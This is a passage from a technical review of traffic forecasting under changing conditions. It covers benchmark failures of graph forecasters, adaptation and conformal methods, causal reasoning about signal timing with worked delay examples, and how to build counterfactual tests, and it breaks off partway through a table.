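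A second benchmark by the same team, *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), casts doubt on this explanation. It included STID, a forecaster with no graph, which predicts each sensor from that sensor's own readings, the time, and an embedding that identifies the sensor. No information passes between sensors, so changed relations between them cannot directly raise its error. Yet on the PEMS08 sensors its error rose from 14.27 in 2016 to 36.76 in 2017, much like the errors of the graph models. Without the sensor embeddings, STID's error rose only from 16.07 to 16.23.

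Memorising facts about individual sensors is therefore enough to cause the failure. Suppose a sensor counted 300 vehicles per interval at 8 a.m. in the training year and now counts 200. An LSTM given recent readings near 200 predicts a value close to 200, but a model with an embedding fitted to this sensor may still shift its forecast towards 300. Dropout randomly blanks part of the embedding during training, so the model relies on it less. With moderate dropout, STID's next-year RMSE on these sensors fell from 54 to 24, while its same-year RMSE changed by about 3.

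Changed relations may still add to the problem, because many graph models build their graphs from the same kind of embedding and some had larger errors than STID. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Graph WaveNet's error on the PEMS08 sensors was 25.41 in the second benchmark but 34.86 in the first, even though the test dates were nearly identical.

It is less clear why individual sensors would look so different after a year. Random sensor faults are unlikely to be the main reason, because they would worsen the LSTM's forecasts too. Faults do occur in this archive. Wang and Liu (2026), in *RiskTraf*, mention detectors that stick on or off, and found implausible speed records in PEMS04 and PEMS08, including positive speeds when no vehicle had passed. But they rate the vehicle counts, which these forecasts use, as usable. General traffic growth also seems too small to explain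 the rise in STID's average error from 9% of the count to 25%.

Recalibrated or replaced detectors are harder to rule out. The version of Kendall's τ that Wang and colleagues print depends on whether a sensor's count is above or below its neighbour's. If two neighbouring sensors count 300 and 280 vehicles, a recalibration that lowers the first count by 10%, to 270, reverses their order even though the traffic is the same. A mistake in matching sensor records between years would also ruin the forecasts of every model that relies on sensor identities, but would not affect the LSTM. Maintenance logs would help to settle this, as would comparing each detector with the next ones along the road, since their counts should be about equal where no ramp lies between them.

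### The pandemic as a test of falling demand

The New York test for 2020 begins on 13 May, during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic. The LSTM, trained on data from the previous spring, became more accurate. Its MAE fell from 5.19 to 4.50 and its percentage error from 26% to 19%. The errors of the other five models rose by 31 to 43%.

The LSTM probably improved because congestion disappeared. *Extending Dynamic Origin-Destination Estimation to Understand Traffic Patterns During COVID-19* (2024) compared estimated traffic flows in Los Angeles County in 2019 and 2020. Flows changed little outside peak hours but dropped much more during them. If New York was similar, the pandemic removed mainly the slow, unstable traffic that is hardest to forecast, which made the task easier for a model that starts from current speeds. In 2021 the LSTM's error was 6.07, higher than before the pandemic.

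A collapse in demand is thus a fairly easy test of a forecaster. In the example lane from the earlier sections, halving demand from 720 to 360 vehicles per hour cuts delay from 26 to 15 seconds, while raising demand by a quarter, to 900, doubles delay to 52.5 seconds. Good results in 2020 are therefore weak evidence that a model would forecast well during an equally unusual increase.

Simple models sometimes lost accuracy too. The second benchmark by Wang and colleagues also compares late 2019 with late 2020 for pedestrians in Zurich and shared bicycles in Chicago. The LSTM's error rose by 20% for the pedestrians and 41% for the bicycles. On the pedestrian counts it still did far better than AGCRN, whose error rose by 72%, but on the bicycles the models without sensor embeddings had almost no advantage over STID. Discarding what a model has memorised about each sensor helps only if recent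 readings still relate to future ones in the same way.

*Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tracked pedestrian counts and the electricity use of a building complex in Melbourne through the first lockdown. Neither fully returned to its earlier pattern when the restrictions ended, so leaving the lockdown months out of the training data would not by itself have restored the old conditions.

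### Ways to make forecasters adapt

Wang and colleagues' remedy replaces the single learned graph with a mixture. They first divide the day into periods between which the relations among sensors differ as much as possible, which gave roughly 23 to 25 periods. Each period has its own "expert", a set of sensor embeddings that, combined with the current traffic, gives the probability of a link between any two sensors. To prepare for situations that no single expert covers, the method withholds the current period's expert during training and learns to imitate it with a weighted mix of the others. In use, the method mixes all the experts, draws a graph from the resulting probabilities and passes it to the forecaster.

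On PEMS04 in 2019, this cut Graph WaveNet's error from 33.16 to 26.01 and MTGNN's from 48.08 to 32.83. Without the practice step, Graph WaveNet's error was 27.66, so most of the gain came from having several graphs. But all five improved models still did worse than the plain LSTM, whose error was 24.26, and they also did worse than it in New York in every later year. On PEMS03, where little had changed, some of them beat the LSTM. The largest improvement in the paper, 56.72% for STAEformer on PEMS07, is not credible, because the reported RMSE of 23.29 is smaller than the MAE of 24.16, which is mathematically impossible.

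The mixture may fall short because it can only recombine relations that occurred at some hour of the training year. Three earlier methods designed for distribution shift, CaST, CauSTG and STONE, had errors of 26 to 29 on PEMS04 in 2019, better than most of the graph models but again worse than the LSTM. On PEMS03 they did worse than the ordinary forecasters in both years.

*RiskTraf* addresses a different weakness, which is that a low average error can hide large errors in congestion. Wang and Liu freeze a trained forecaster and add a small network that corrects its output. They rank traffic states by standardised occupancy minus standardised speed and divide them into four groups, from free-flowing to congested. They train the correction network to minimise the average error plus a penalty on differences between the groups' errors. If the groups have errors of 10, 12, 14 and 24, the average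 is 15 and the variance is 29. Four groups with errors of 15 have the same average but no variance, so their penalty is lower. Further penalty terms apply when a more congested group has a larger error than a less congested one. If the correction does not reduce the error on validation data, the method discards it.

Wang and Liu's method improved STDN, the most accurate of the twelve forecasters they tested, by 3 to 6% on four new Californian datasets. The biggest gains were in models that had trained badly. DCRNN's error on one dataset, for example, fell from 111 to 26, when most other models were already at about 16 to 25. Wang and Liu did not test on a later year. Their method is relevant here mainly because it puts weight on traffic near capacity, where a change of signal timing matters most.

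Prompt tuning, a technique from language modelling, also leaves the trained forecaster unchanged but edits its input. In SimpleST, by Zhang and colleagues, a small network adds a correction to the recent readings before they enter the forecaster. It can learn, for instance, to compensate for a change in scale or a slight shift in the timing of the daily pattern. Only this network, with less than 2% of the parameters, trains on recent data. After tuning on two weeks of data, errors typically fell by 3 to 6%. For the forecaster ASTGNN on PEMS04, the error fell from 20.33 to 19.47, compared with 20.01 after retraining the whole model on the same two weeks. On PEMS08, full retraining gave a lower error than prompt tuning, 15.98 against 16.24. These tests used the last fifth of the usual short datasets, where the models' accuracy had hardly declined before tuning.

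*When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents REMIND, a forecasting method that searches a store of past hours for the ones most like the current hour and retrieves what happened next. If the matches are close and their outcomes agree, the forecast relies mostly on them. Otherwise it relies more on a second prediction, made from the current readings and their deviation from the retrieved ones. On Californian traffic data, REMIND had a mean absolute error of 16.63, against 17.91 for the best of eight other probabilistic methods.

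In the example lane, the cut in green time raised delay from 26 to 60 seconds at the same traffic count. Such a memory would help here if it contained hours under both plans, because the method would detect that their delays differ. If it contained only hours under the old plan, the current hour would resemble them, and every match would have a delay of 26 seconds. The method would then be most confident in its prediction just after the retiming, when it would predict 26 seconds and the actual delay would be 60.

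### Updating after deployment

The remaining approach is to adapt the forecaster while it is in use. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes three forms. Normalisation methods such as RevIN rescale each input window by its own mean and spread, then undo the rescaling on the output. Online forecasting updates the model itself as observations arrive. Test-time adaptation keeps the trained model frozen and updates only small modules attached to it.

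These methods differ in the data they learn from. According to *Learning from Yesterday's Error* (2026), a paper on traffic demand, ADCSD adjusts itself using observed history, while PETSA and TAFAS also use the part of the forecast period that has already passed. Fifteen minutes into an hour-long forecast, for example, three of its twelve values are known.

The benefit of updating depends heavily on the underlying model. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025) compared several updating methods on a common traffic dataset. For the forecaster iTransformer, the error fell from 0.4188 to 0.4001 with TAFAS and to 0.3820 with the paper's own method, ADAPT-Z. For SOFTS, which started with a lower error, the best method reduced it only from 0.3559 to 0.3520. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), an audit of shift measures for traffic forecasters, cites studies in which continual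 adaptation did worse than no adaptation, and in which performance deteriorated when successive inputs were strongly correlated, as successive traffic readings nearly always are.

Every form of updating involves a delay. The error of a one-hour forecast is fully known only after an hour, and it may take days to collect data from both the quiet periods and the peaks of a new signal plan. Updating could therefore correct a forecaster after a retiming, but not beforehand, when no data from the new plan exist.

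### Prediction intervals and what they guarantee

A reliable margin of error would help when a forecaster can't stay accurate. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a popular way to construct one because it works with any forecaster and does not assume a particular distribution of errors.

*Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) describes split conformal prediction, which sets aside calibration data that the model did not train on and records the size of each forecast error on that data. If there are 99 errors and the 90th smallest is 30 vehicles, the 90% interval for a new forecast is the forecast plus or minus 30 vehicles.

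The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new error is as likely as any of the 99 old ones to hold each rank from smallest to largest, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100. This requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. But *CONTINA* (2025), a paper on intervals for traffic demand, points out that future traffic patterns usually differ from past ones, so the guarantee no longer applies.

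If Graph WaveNet's errors on PEMS04 were normally distributed with the reported averages, a 90% interval calibrated in 2018 would be about ±38 vehicles, and in 2019 it would contain the true count 64% of the time. An interval calibrated the same way for MTGNN would contain the true count about 50% of the time in 2019.

Even without drift, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. An interval of fixed width is too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. If 80% of intervals are for quiet traffic and 97% of those contain the true value, coverage in congested traffic could be as low as 62% with the average still at 90%. Some methods therefore vary the width with the input, but they also learn how to do this from past data.

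Online conformal prediction adjusts the width according to recent performance. In the original method by Gibbs and Candès, which *CONTINA* builds on, the working miss rate α changes after each forecast:

α(new) = α(old) + γ (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.001. One miss balances nine hits, so over a long period the miss rate approaches the target even if traffic drifts. The method guarantees nothing about any particular hour, and after a sudden change the intervals widen only after some have missed.

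### Detecting unfamiliar traffic before the errors appear

Ideally, a forecaster's uncertainty estimate would give a warning before its first bad forecast. Researchers usually separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the traffic and the measurements, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Only epistemic uncertainty should rise in unfamiliar conditions, and many models do not represent it fully. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes this limitation in its own model, which estimates flows across a city. The model's parameters are fixed after training, so it may be overconfident when traffic is unlike the training data.

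Measuring epistemic uncertainty properly would not fully solve the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that this uncertainty shrinks as a model receives more ordinary data, because the data narrow down its parameters. A forecaster trained on ten years of records from one signal plan could have very little uncertainty about its parameters and still be wrong under another plan.

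Monitoring prediction errors is more dependable but slower. In the related field of predicting individual vehicles' paths, Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, note that predictions often fail while the paths still look plausible and the reported uncertainty does not rise. They monitor the sequence of errors for a change in how it behaves, with guarantees on the false-alarm rate and the detection delay. But *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) argues that any detector that relies on past errors is too late to give a real-time warning.

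Similarity to past data can be computed immediately because it needs only the current readings. Lv and colleagues found that lower similarity and more varied outcomes were associated with larger errors, but they used hydrological data, not traffic data. Unusual conditions don't always lead to large errors, as the LSTM did better in New York in 2020 than before. A planned retiming doesn't require a statistical detector, because the city knows the date and could flag every later forecast until the model has been shown to work under the new plan.

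### Why these tests do not cover retiming

The Californian data come from freeways, which have no signals apart from ramp meters. The New York sensors are mostly on major arterials and highways, so traffic lights may affect some of their readings, but the dataset contains only speeds, not signal plans. If the city retimed any of those lights between 2019 and 2022, the effect is mixed in with those of the pandemic, roadworks and other changes.

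The LSTM's accuracy in later years is not evidence that it would stay accurate after signal changes. Its accuracy lasted because, on these roads, the relation between one hour's readings and the next hour's changed little from year to year. Retiming signals can change that relation overnight. A closer test would need detector records from signalised streets and a log of when each signal plan was in force, so that researchers could compare a forecaster's errors just before and just after each change.

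## Forecasting what will happen and predicting the effect of a change

Suppose a city logged its signal plan and the measured delay for every hour over several years. A model fitted to this log with cycle length as an input could learn how delay varies with cycle length. Its predictions for a new plan could still be badly wrong, because the log also reflects why each plan was running.

### Three questions about a 130-second cycle

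Let Y be the average delay in a given hour and C the signal's cycle length in seconds. An engineer can ask how long the delay is during hours when the cycle is 130 seconds. The answer is P(Y | C = 130), the distribution of delay among the hours in which the signal happened to run that cycle. This is an observational question, so past records are enough to answer it.

The engineer can also ask how long the delay would be if the city set the cycle to 130 seconds. That is an interventional question, and its answer is P(Y | do(C = 130)). The "do" means that somebody fixes the cycle length, regardless of the value the usual process would have produced.

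Finally, the engineer can ask a counterfactual question about one particular morning. Given the known delay with a 130-second cycle, how long would the same traffic have waited with a 70-second cycle?

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), explains such differences by treating the world as a small computer program. For a signal, the program could have three lines, which draw the demand at random, set the cycle length C according to demand, and compute the delay from both. To answer the observational question, we run the program many times and keep only the runs with a 130-second cycle. Most of these will be busy hours. To answer the interventional question, we replace the second line with C := 130 and keep every run, busy or quiet.

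### Why long cycles go with long delays

The second line of the program describes real practice. Webster's rule gives the cycle length that minimizes delay as (1.5L + 5)/(1 − S), where L is the lost time per cycle and S is the sum of the critical flow ratios. A phase's critical flow ratio is the highest flow ratio among the lanes it serves. More traffic raises S and so lengthens the recommended cycle. Adaptive controllers respond to traffic continuously. According to *CASTANET* (Kitahara, Shirakami and colleagues, 2026), Tokyo's signal control uses queue lengths because its sensors are too sparse to count the vehicles in each queue.

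An example intersection has two phases, 12 seconds of lost time per cycle and a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour on each critical lane. At the peak, each of the two lanes receives 738 vehicles per hour, so the critical flow ratios are 0.41 each and sum to 0.82. Webster's rule gives a cycle length of 128 seconds, and the city uses 130. Off-peak, each lane receives 450 vehicles per hour and the ratios sum to 0.50. The rule gives 46 seconds, but the city uses 70 to give pedestrians time to cross.

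If the two phases share the green equally, X equals S × C/(C − 12). The table shows X and the delay from the Highway Capacity Manual's formula for a 15-minute analysis period.

| Traffic | 70-second cycle | 130-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak, 450 vehicles/h per lane | X = 0.60, delay 19.6 s | X = 0.55, delay 28.5 s |
| Peak, 738 vehicles/h per lane | X = 0.99, delay 50.9 s | X = 0.90, delay 48.1 s |

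If the city always follows its schedule, the log contains only the delays of 19.6 and 48.1 seconds. A model without demand data learns that the longer cycle goes with 28.5 seconds more delay, so its predictions favor a 70-second cycle for the peak. But that change would raise X from 0.90 to 0.99 and slightly increase the delay. This is an example of confounding. Demand affects both the cycle length and the delay, so the two rise together even where a longer cycle reduces delay.

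The shorter cycle leaves almost no spare capacity, so it can add much more than three seconds of delay. If the peak lasts an hour instead of 15 minutes, the formula gives 51 seconds of delay with the long cycle and 77 with the short one. With 5% more traffic, X reaches 1.04 under the short cycle and the queue keeps growing until the peak ends.

Research on road building has the same difficulty. Access Magazine's *Induced travel studies inducing bad investments* reports that in California every 10% increase in traffic was associated with a 3% increase in road capacity. Some of the correlation between capacity and traffic therefore exists because governments build roads where traffic is already heavy.

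### Correcting for demand

The usual remedy is to compare hours with similar demand. With Z for the demand level, Hardt and Recht's adjustment formula reads:

P(Y | do(C = c)) = Σ P(Y | C = c, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all demand levels z

Adjusting for demand means estimating delay under a given cycle length separately at each demand level, then weighting each level by how common it is overall, rather than by how common it is when that cycle length is used.

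Suppose peak and off-peak hours are equally common, and the city runs the 130-second cycle in 90% of peak hours and 10% of off-peak hours. The average delay in the log is then 46.2 seconds for the long cycle and 22.7 for the short one. After adjusting for peak and off-peak hours, the averages are 38.3 and 35.3, so the long cycle's apparent extra delay falls from 23.5 seconds to 3. Within peak hours, the long cycle has about 3 seconds less delay than the short one, as expected.

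Adjusting for demand requires overlap, meaning that each cycle length sometimes runs at each demand level. If the city never runs a 70-second cycle at the peak, any model must extrapolate to predict its effect there.

Adjusting for demand also requires accurate demand data. Suppose the log puts 20% of all hours in the wrong demand class. Of the hours recorded as peak, 97% really are peak hours when the cycle is 130 seconds, but only 31% are when it is 70 seconds. The rest are mislabelled quiet hours. The average delay is 47.6 seconds in the first group and 29.2 seconds in the second, so even after adjustment the model predicts that the shorter cycle will save 18 seconds at the peak. Such errors are likely because stop-line counts understate demand when the queue does not clear.

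Adding more variables does not always help. Hardt and Recht warn against controlling for a mediator, a variable through which the cause has its effect. Queue length is a mediator here because a new cycle length changes delay largely by changing the queue. A model that compares only hours with equal queues would miss most of that effect.

Randomising the cycle length would break its link with demand. A city could toss a coin each morning to choose between two plans. *DeepSWIP* (2026), which combines neural networks with logical rules, includes a SUMO simulation in which random assignment determines whether a carpool lane keeps its restriction or opens to all traffic. Training surrogate models on randomly chosen signal plans also avoids the link between plan and demand inside the simulator.

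Conclusions from purely observational data should be more modest. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (Li and Ortiz, 2026) presents software that uses dashboard camera records to answer questions such as how rain would change traffic density. The software reports which variables it adjusted for and which assumptions it made. Li and Ortiz intend it for generating hypotheses, not for making definitive causal claims.

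### What one morning's traffic would have done

The answer to a counterfactual question takes into account what happened on a specific occasion. Hardt and Recht illustrate this with a driver who chooses between two routes by tossing a coin. On half of all mornings traffic is bad everywhere, and each route independently has an accident with probability 1/2. Before the driver sets out, the chance that a given route is clear is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the driver gets stuck, the probability that traffic is bad everywhere that morning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the probability that the other route would have been clear is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

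The general calculation has three steps. Abduction updates beliefs about the unobserved conditions based on what happened, action changes the variable in question, and prediction computes the result using the updated beliefs.

Suppose that this morning, with the usual 130-second cycle, the delay at the intersection above was 55 seconds instead of the expected 48. If heavier traffic was the reason, the formula implies about 775 vehicles per hour on each critical lane instead of 738. With a 70-second cycle, the delay for that traffic would have been 64 seconds, compared with the interventional answer of 51 seconds for an ordinary peak.

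But the extra seven seconds could also have occurred at normal demand if more vehicles than usual arrived on red, making uniform delay about 22% higher than normal. The same percentage increase under the short cycle would give a total delay of 55 seconds, so the shorter cycle would have made no difference. We can't tell from the measured delay which explanation is right. Hardt and Recht note that two causal models can even agree about every intervention and still give different counterfactual answers.

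Giving a learned model a different action is therefore not enough to produce a counterfactual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes this point about models that predict what a self-driving car will see next. Researchers commonly give such a model the history and an alternative action and call the output a counterfactual. The output may be plausible, but a counterfactual must also use what the actual outcome revealed about that episode. *On Counterfactual Interventions in Vector Autoregressive Models* (Butler, Iloska and Djurić, 2024) states the corresponding requirement for time series, which is that the random disturbances must be the same in the real and hypothetical cases. In a linear model, the disturbances cancel out when one case is subtracted from the other. Queues near capacity are not linear, so their disturbances must be estimated.

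For choosing next year's signal plan, a city needs the interventional answer. The counterfactual matters for judging whether this morning's plan was a mistake.

### When drivers respond to the new plan

All these calculations assume that the new plan leaves demand unchanged. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adapt to the policy in force. This became known as the Lucas critique. In traffic, drivers who avoided a slow signal may return once it improves.

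*Generated Traffic and Induced Travel* (Litman, 2025) divides the traffic that fills new road capacity into diverted traffic and induced travel. Diverted traffic consists of trips that move to another time, route or destination. Induced travel consists of longer trips, new trips and trips that people used to make by other means. Litman writes about road expansion, but a longer green also adds capacity for one movement, and rerouting is probably the most common response.

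The example lane from the earlier sections has a 90-second cycle, 720 vehicles per hour and 26.1 seconds of delay. Raising its green ratio from 0.50 to 0.55 cuts the delay to 19.9 seconds if demand stays the same. If the faster trip attracts 10% more traffic, the delay falls only to 23.0 seconds, which is half the predicted saving. The loss to the city may be smaller, since vehicles that switch to this street reduce traffic on others, but a model of one intersection cannot show that.

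Holding demand fixed is reasonable over short periods. Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control*, simulated nine intersections in Xuancheng, China, with demand reconstructed from real records and supplied as an external input. Their predictive controllers look 60 seconds ahead, and most vehicles that can reach a signal in that time are already nearby. Holding demand fixed is also fairly safe for small changes on streets without a parallel route.

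When an incident is sudden, it is safe to assume that the number of trips stays the same, but less safe to assume that their routes do. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* inserts lane-blocking incidents into a simulation of Nashville without changing the demand files. Few people cancel a trip because of a blockage that began ten minutes ago, but drivers with navigation apps may well go around it.

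The assumption is weakest for a permanent retiming of a busy corridor. Under UK appraisal guidance for transport schemes, quoted in TransportXtra's *Induced demand or induced traffic modelling vs monitoring*, planners should estimate demand effects "unless there is a compelling reason for not doing so". A simple check is to repeat the comparison with more traffic. At the intersection with 12 seconds of lost time, 5% more peak traffic gives a delay of 55 seconds with the 130-second cycle and 64 seconds with the 70-second cycle, so the longer cycle is still the better choice.

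### TraffNet: modelling trips and routes

A model can include rerouting if it represents where people are going. *TraffNet* (Xu, Ai and colleagues, 2023) is a neural network built around origin-destination demand, the number of vehicles travelling from each starting point to each destination. Its graph has separate nodes for origin-destination pairs, the routes that serve each pair, and road segments.

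TraffNet first processes the segments of each route in both directions, since traffic moves forwards along a route and congestion spreads backwards. It then compares the routes for the same trip and estimates the share of drivers who take each. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, it assigns 70 of 100 vehicles to one route and 30 to the other. For each segment, it combines the information from all routes that use it, and a recurrent network predicts volumes from the sequence of these summaries. To ask a what-if question, the user changes the demand or a segment's attributes.

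The researchers tested TraffNet on SUMO simulations of part of Shenyang, China, with 254 road segments and 86 intersections. They inferred the demand from 28 days of real traffic data. A second dataset covers 14 simulated days with accidents and traffic restrictions, which cut the capacity of randomly chosen segments. The models predicted volumes in two-minute steps.

On the dataset with disruptions, TraffNet's RMSE one step ahead was 1.42 vehicles, against 1.66 for the best baseline, the historical average. The usual graph forecasters did worse than that average, with errors of at least 1.70. Twelve minutes ahead, TraffNet's lead over the best baseline shrank from 15% to less than 3%, possibly because many of the trips in its demand data had ended by then. In one simulated accident, it correctly predicted that most drivers would switch to a particular alternative route.

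A version with every demand value set to 1 had an error of 1.53, so nearly half of the improvement came from the demand data and the rest from other features of the model. The errors are averages over the whole network, most of which the disruptions did not affect. The simulated disruptions occurred at random, so the test did not include the kind of confounding that links cycle length to demand.

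TraffNet needs current origin-destination demand, which cities rarely measure, and enough vehicle trajectories to list the routes people use. It can shift trips between routes, but the user has to supply any change in the number of trips. It also cannot yet predict the effect of changing signals. Xu and colleagues suggest adding signal phases in future work, which would require features describing the signals at each intersection.

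Later work on learned traffic assignment covers a wider range of networks and demands. *Assignment* here means calculating which routes drivers take when their choices affect each other's travel times. *Multi-Class Traffic Assignment using Multi-View Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks* (2025) scales the demand for each trip by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, varies road capacities and closes some roads. *Metalearning traffic assignment for network disruptions with graph convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses 24,864 calculated assignments for a network in eastern Massachusetts, from 336 sets of road closures with 74 demand patterns each. Such models could represent a longer green as extra capacity on a road. But the 2026 dataset comes from static assignment, which calculates one steady flow per road and has no cycles or offsets.

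### MSCT: learning the effect of crashes from records

*MSCT* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024) addresses confounding directly, treating crashes as the intervention. Crashes do not happen at random. If one happens just as the rush hour ends, speeds may rise afterwards, and a model could learn that crashes speed up traffic. It should instead learn how much faster traffic would have been without the crash.

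MSCT is based on a statistical method called the marginal structural model, which corrects for this by reweighting the data. The weight for a crash is its probability given only past crashes, divided by its probability given the full traffic history. If the first probability is 0.5%, a crash in dense traffic, where the second is 2%, counts as a quarter of a crash, and a crash in light traffic, where the second is 0.1%, counts as five. In the reweighted data, crashes are no more common in dense traffic than in light traffic.

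MSCT draws on this idea, but its published training objective does not multiply errors by the weights. One part of the network estimates the chance of a crash from earlier crashes. Another part, a transformer, learns a summary of the traffic history that is useful for predicting speed but not for predicting whether a crash is about to happen.

Nobody can observe the same traffic with and without a crash, so Li and colleagues also generated artificial speed data with both outcomes. They trained on 1,000 sequences and tested on 100. MSCT's RMSE for speed six steps ahead was 11.9, compared with 12.8 for the best competing method and 14.8 for the best ordinary recurrent network. Its error in estimating the effect of a crash one step afterwards was 13.6. This was the lowest of ten methods but still large, since the average crash in these data cuts speed by about 32%, or 26 units at a speed of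 80. Removing the balancing terms raised the six-step speed error by only 4%, while replacing the transformer with an older design raised it by 13%.

The real data came from Interstate 5 in Washington State between November 2019 and May 2021, in five-minute intervals. MSCT's error for forecasts half an hour ahead was 5.04, compared with 5.16 for an earlier causal model and 7.3 to 8.8 for ordinary recurrent networks. This test covers only what happened after real crashes, so it cannot confirm the predictions for crashes that did not happen.

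MSCT relies on three assumptions, which would also apply to a model of signal timing trained on records:

- Consistency: the outcome recorded under a plan is the outcome that plan would produce if somebody chose it. This fails if the log says 130 seconds but the controller often cut the cycle short.
- Positivity: every plan had some chance of running in every traffic state. This is the overlap condition again.
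- Exchangeability: the data include everything that influenced both the choice of plan and the delay. A football match that the engineers knew about but the log omits would violate this.

Positivity does not hold even in MSCT's artificial data, because the paper defines it so that a recent average of one recorded variable fully determines whether a crash occurs. The methods therefore had to extrapolate to the missing cases, and their success depended partly on how simple the artificial process was.

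Crashes on one road also affect traffic on others, but MSCT represents these effects only through speeds and congestion up to two miles away. *CASTANET* combines a similar balancing method with a graph of the road network. Kitahara and colleagues used seven months of records from 2,032 road segments in Tokyo to predict queue lengths up to an hour ahead. Accidents occurred in only 0.01% of the samples, but they were partly predictable. Given one sample with an accident and one without, a separate network used the recent traffic and accident history to identify the one with the accident 84% of the time.

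*CASTANET* had an RMSE of 41.8 metres overall, 4% lower than the best outside model. After accidents, its error was 160 metres, compared with 178 for a version that used reweighting instead of balancing. These errors varied by 26 to 34 metres across five overlapping datasets, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When Kitahara and colleagues changed the model's input to show no accident, its predictions of the actual queues got worse in the two cases they plotted. The model therefore uses the accident input, but nobody knows how long the queues would have been without the accidents.

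Such balancing would be harder to apply to signal timing, because engineers and controllers choose cycle lengths based on demand, whereas accidents are only loosely related to traffic conditions. A summary of the traffic that could not be used to predict the cycle length would have to omit most of the information about demand, which is what a model most needs to predict delay.

### Counterfactual explanations

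Some papers use "counterfactual" in a different sense. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a model's inputs that would change its output. It describes the model and does not predict what would happen on the road.

Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Traffic Forecasting*, trained a forecaster on one month of speeds from 3,169 road segments in Thousand Oaks, California. Its inputs included the speed limit, the number of lanes and the number of nearby amenities such as restaurants and car parks. They searched for input changes that would raise the predicted speed on a suburban road segment from 30 to 56 km/h, keeping the changes small and close to observed data.

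The selected explanation reached 54.65 km/h by raising the speed limit from 72 to about 106 km/h and generally adding amenities along the road. For weekday afternoons, the search removed 19 lanes in total across the segments of the same road. Wang and colleagues suggest that fewer lanes upstream could limit the number of cars and smooth the flow. That is possible, but the model's data contained no evidence for it, because the number of lanes on each road was constant. Lane counts varied only between roads, which also differ in many other ways. The forecaster's R² of 0.93 on ordinary data does not make these changes any more reliable as advice.

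The same applies to signals. For the model that learned from the city's log without demand data, "the predicted delay would be 28.5 seconds shorter with a 70-second cycle" is a correct explanation of the prediction, but a city that switched to a 70-second cycle at the peak would make the delay longer.

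## How a counterfactual test of a traffic model is built

A test can catch such a mistake before a city acts on it if the test includes the delay for the same traffic under both plans. Ordinary test data contain only the delay under the plan that ran, so the tester has to produce the delay under the other plan. The tester also has to make sure that the training data did not contain nearly the same cases.

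### Where the true answers come from

The delay formula is the easiest source of ground truth and is useful for debugging, but it describes one approach to an intersection at a time. A field test includes real drivers, but a street can run only one signal plan at a time, so each comparison takes weeks and yields an average effect. Most tests use microsimulation because it can run any signal plan with any traffic.

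### Choosing plans and traffic

The signal control variables are usually cycle length, the green ratio of each phase, offset and phase order, plus the minimum and maximum green times at actuated signals. The demand variables are the volume on each approach, the share of vehicles turning and how sharply traffic peaks.

Leaving out a setting that looks minor can spoil the test. Aharoni (2026), in *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control*, simulated 4.2 square kilometres of central Tel Aviv with synthetic traffic. In the heaviest traffic, time spent per trip was 57% higher than under a fixed plan when the actuated signals' maximum green was twice the planned green, but 71% lower when it was 1.25 times the planned green. A predictor that receives only the label "actuated" cannot distinguish these two cases.

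A factorial design runs every combination of the chosen values. *Introducing a Cost-Effective Approach for Improving the Arterial Traffic Performance* (2018) did this for a street with three intersections, using ten random seeds per combination, and needed 1,440 runs. A larger design with four cycle lengths, three green ratios, five offsets and six volumes has 360 combinations, or 3,600 runs with ten seeds each. Adding four turning shares raises the total to 14,400 runs.

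A Latin hypercube design keeps the number of scenarios fixed however many variables there are. It divides the range of each variable into as many equal slices as there are scenarios and uses every slice once. With 200 scenarios and cycle lengths from 60 to 160 seconds, each slice is half a second wide. But no two scenarios have the same traffic, so the effects of different signal plans can't be separated from the effects of different traffic. A sensible compromise is to draw the traffic scenarios from a Latin hypercube and run each one under every plan on a fixed list. With 100 traffic scenarios, eight plans and ten random seeds, that takes 8,000 runs.

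Both designs include short cycles with heavy traffic, which a city's own records usually lack. The resulting values of X are still worth checking, because covering volumes and green ratios evenly does not cover the ratio of demand to capacity evenly.

### Withholding blocks instead of random rows

If the data contain cycles of 88, 90 and 92 seconds, a random split will often put the 90-second case in the test set and the other two in the training set. The model then only has to interpolate between cycle lengths a few seconds apart.

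*A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction*, the study of road blockages in Nashville, has this problem in its time windows. Consecutive windows share 14 of their 15 minutes, and the researchers split them at random, so they describe their test results as optimistic. The error was 9.67% of travel time on that test set and 13.62% for blockages at thirty locations withheld from training. (Travel times varied by 7.4% between random seeds under identical conditions, so part of either error is noise.)

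Which block to withhold depends on what the city wants to ask:

| Withheld from training | Example | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| A band of cycle lengths inside the range | 95 to 115 s | Interpolation between familiar cycles |
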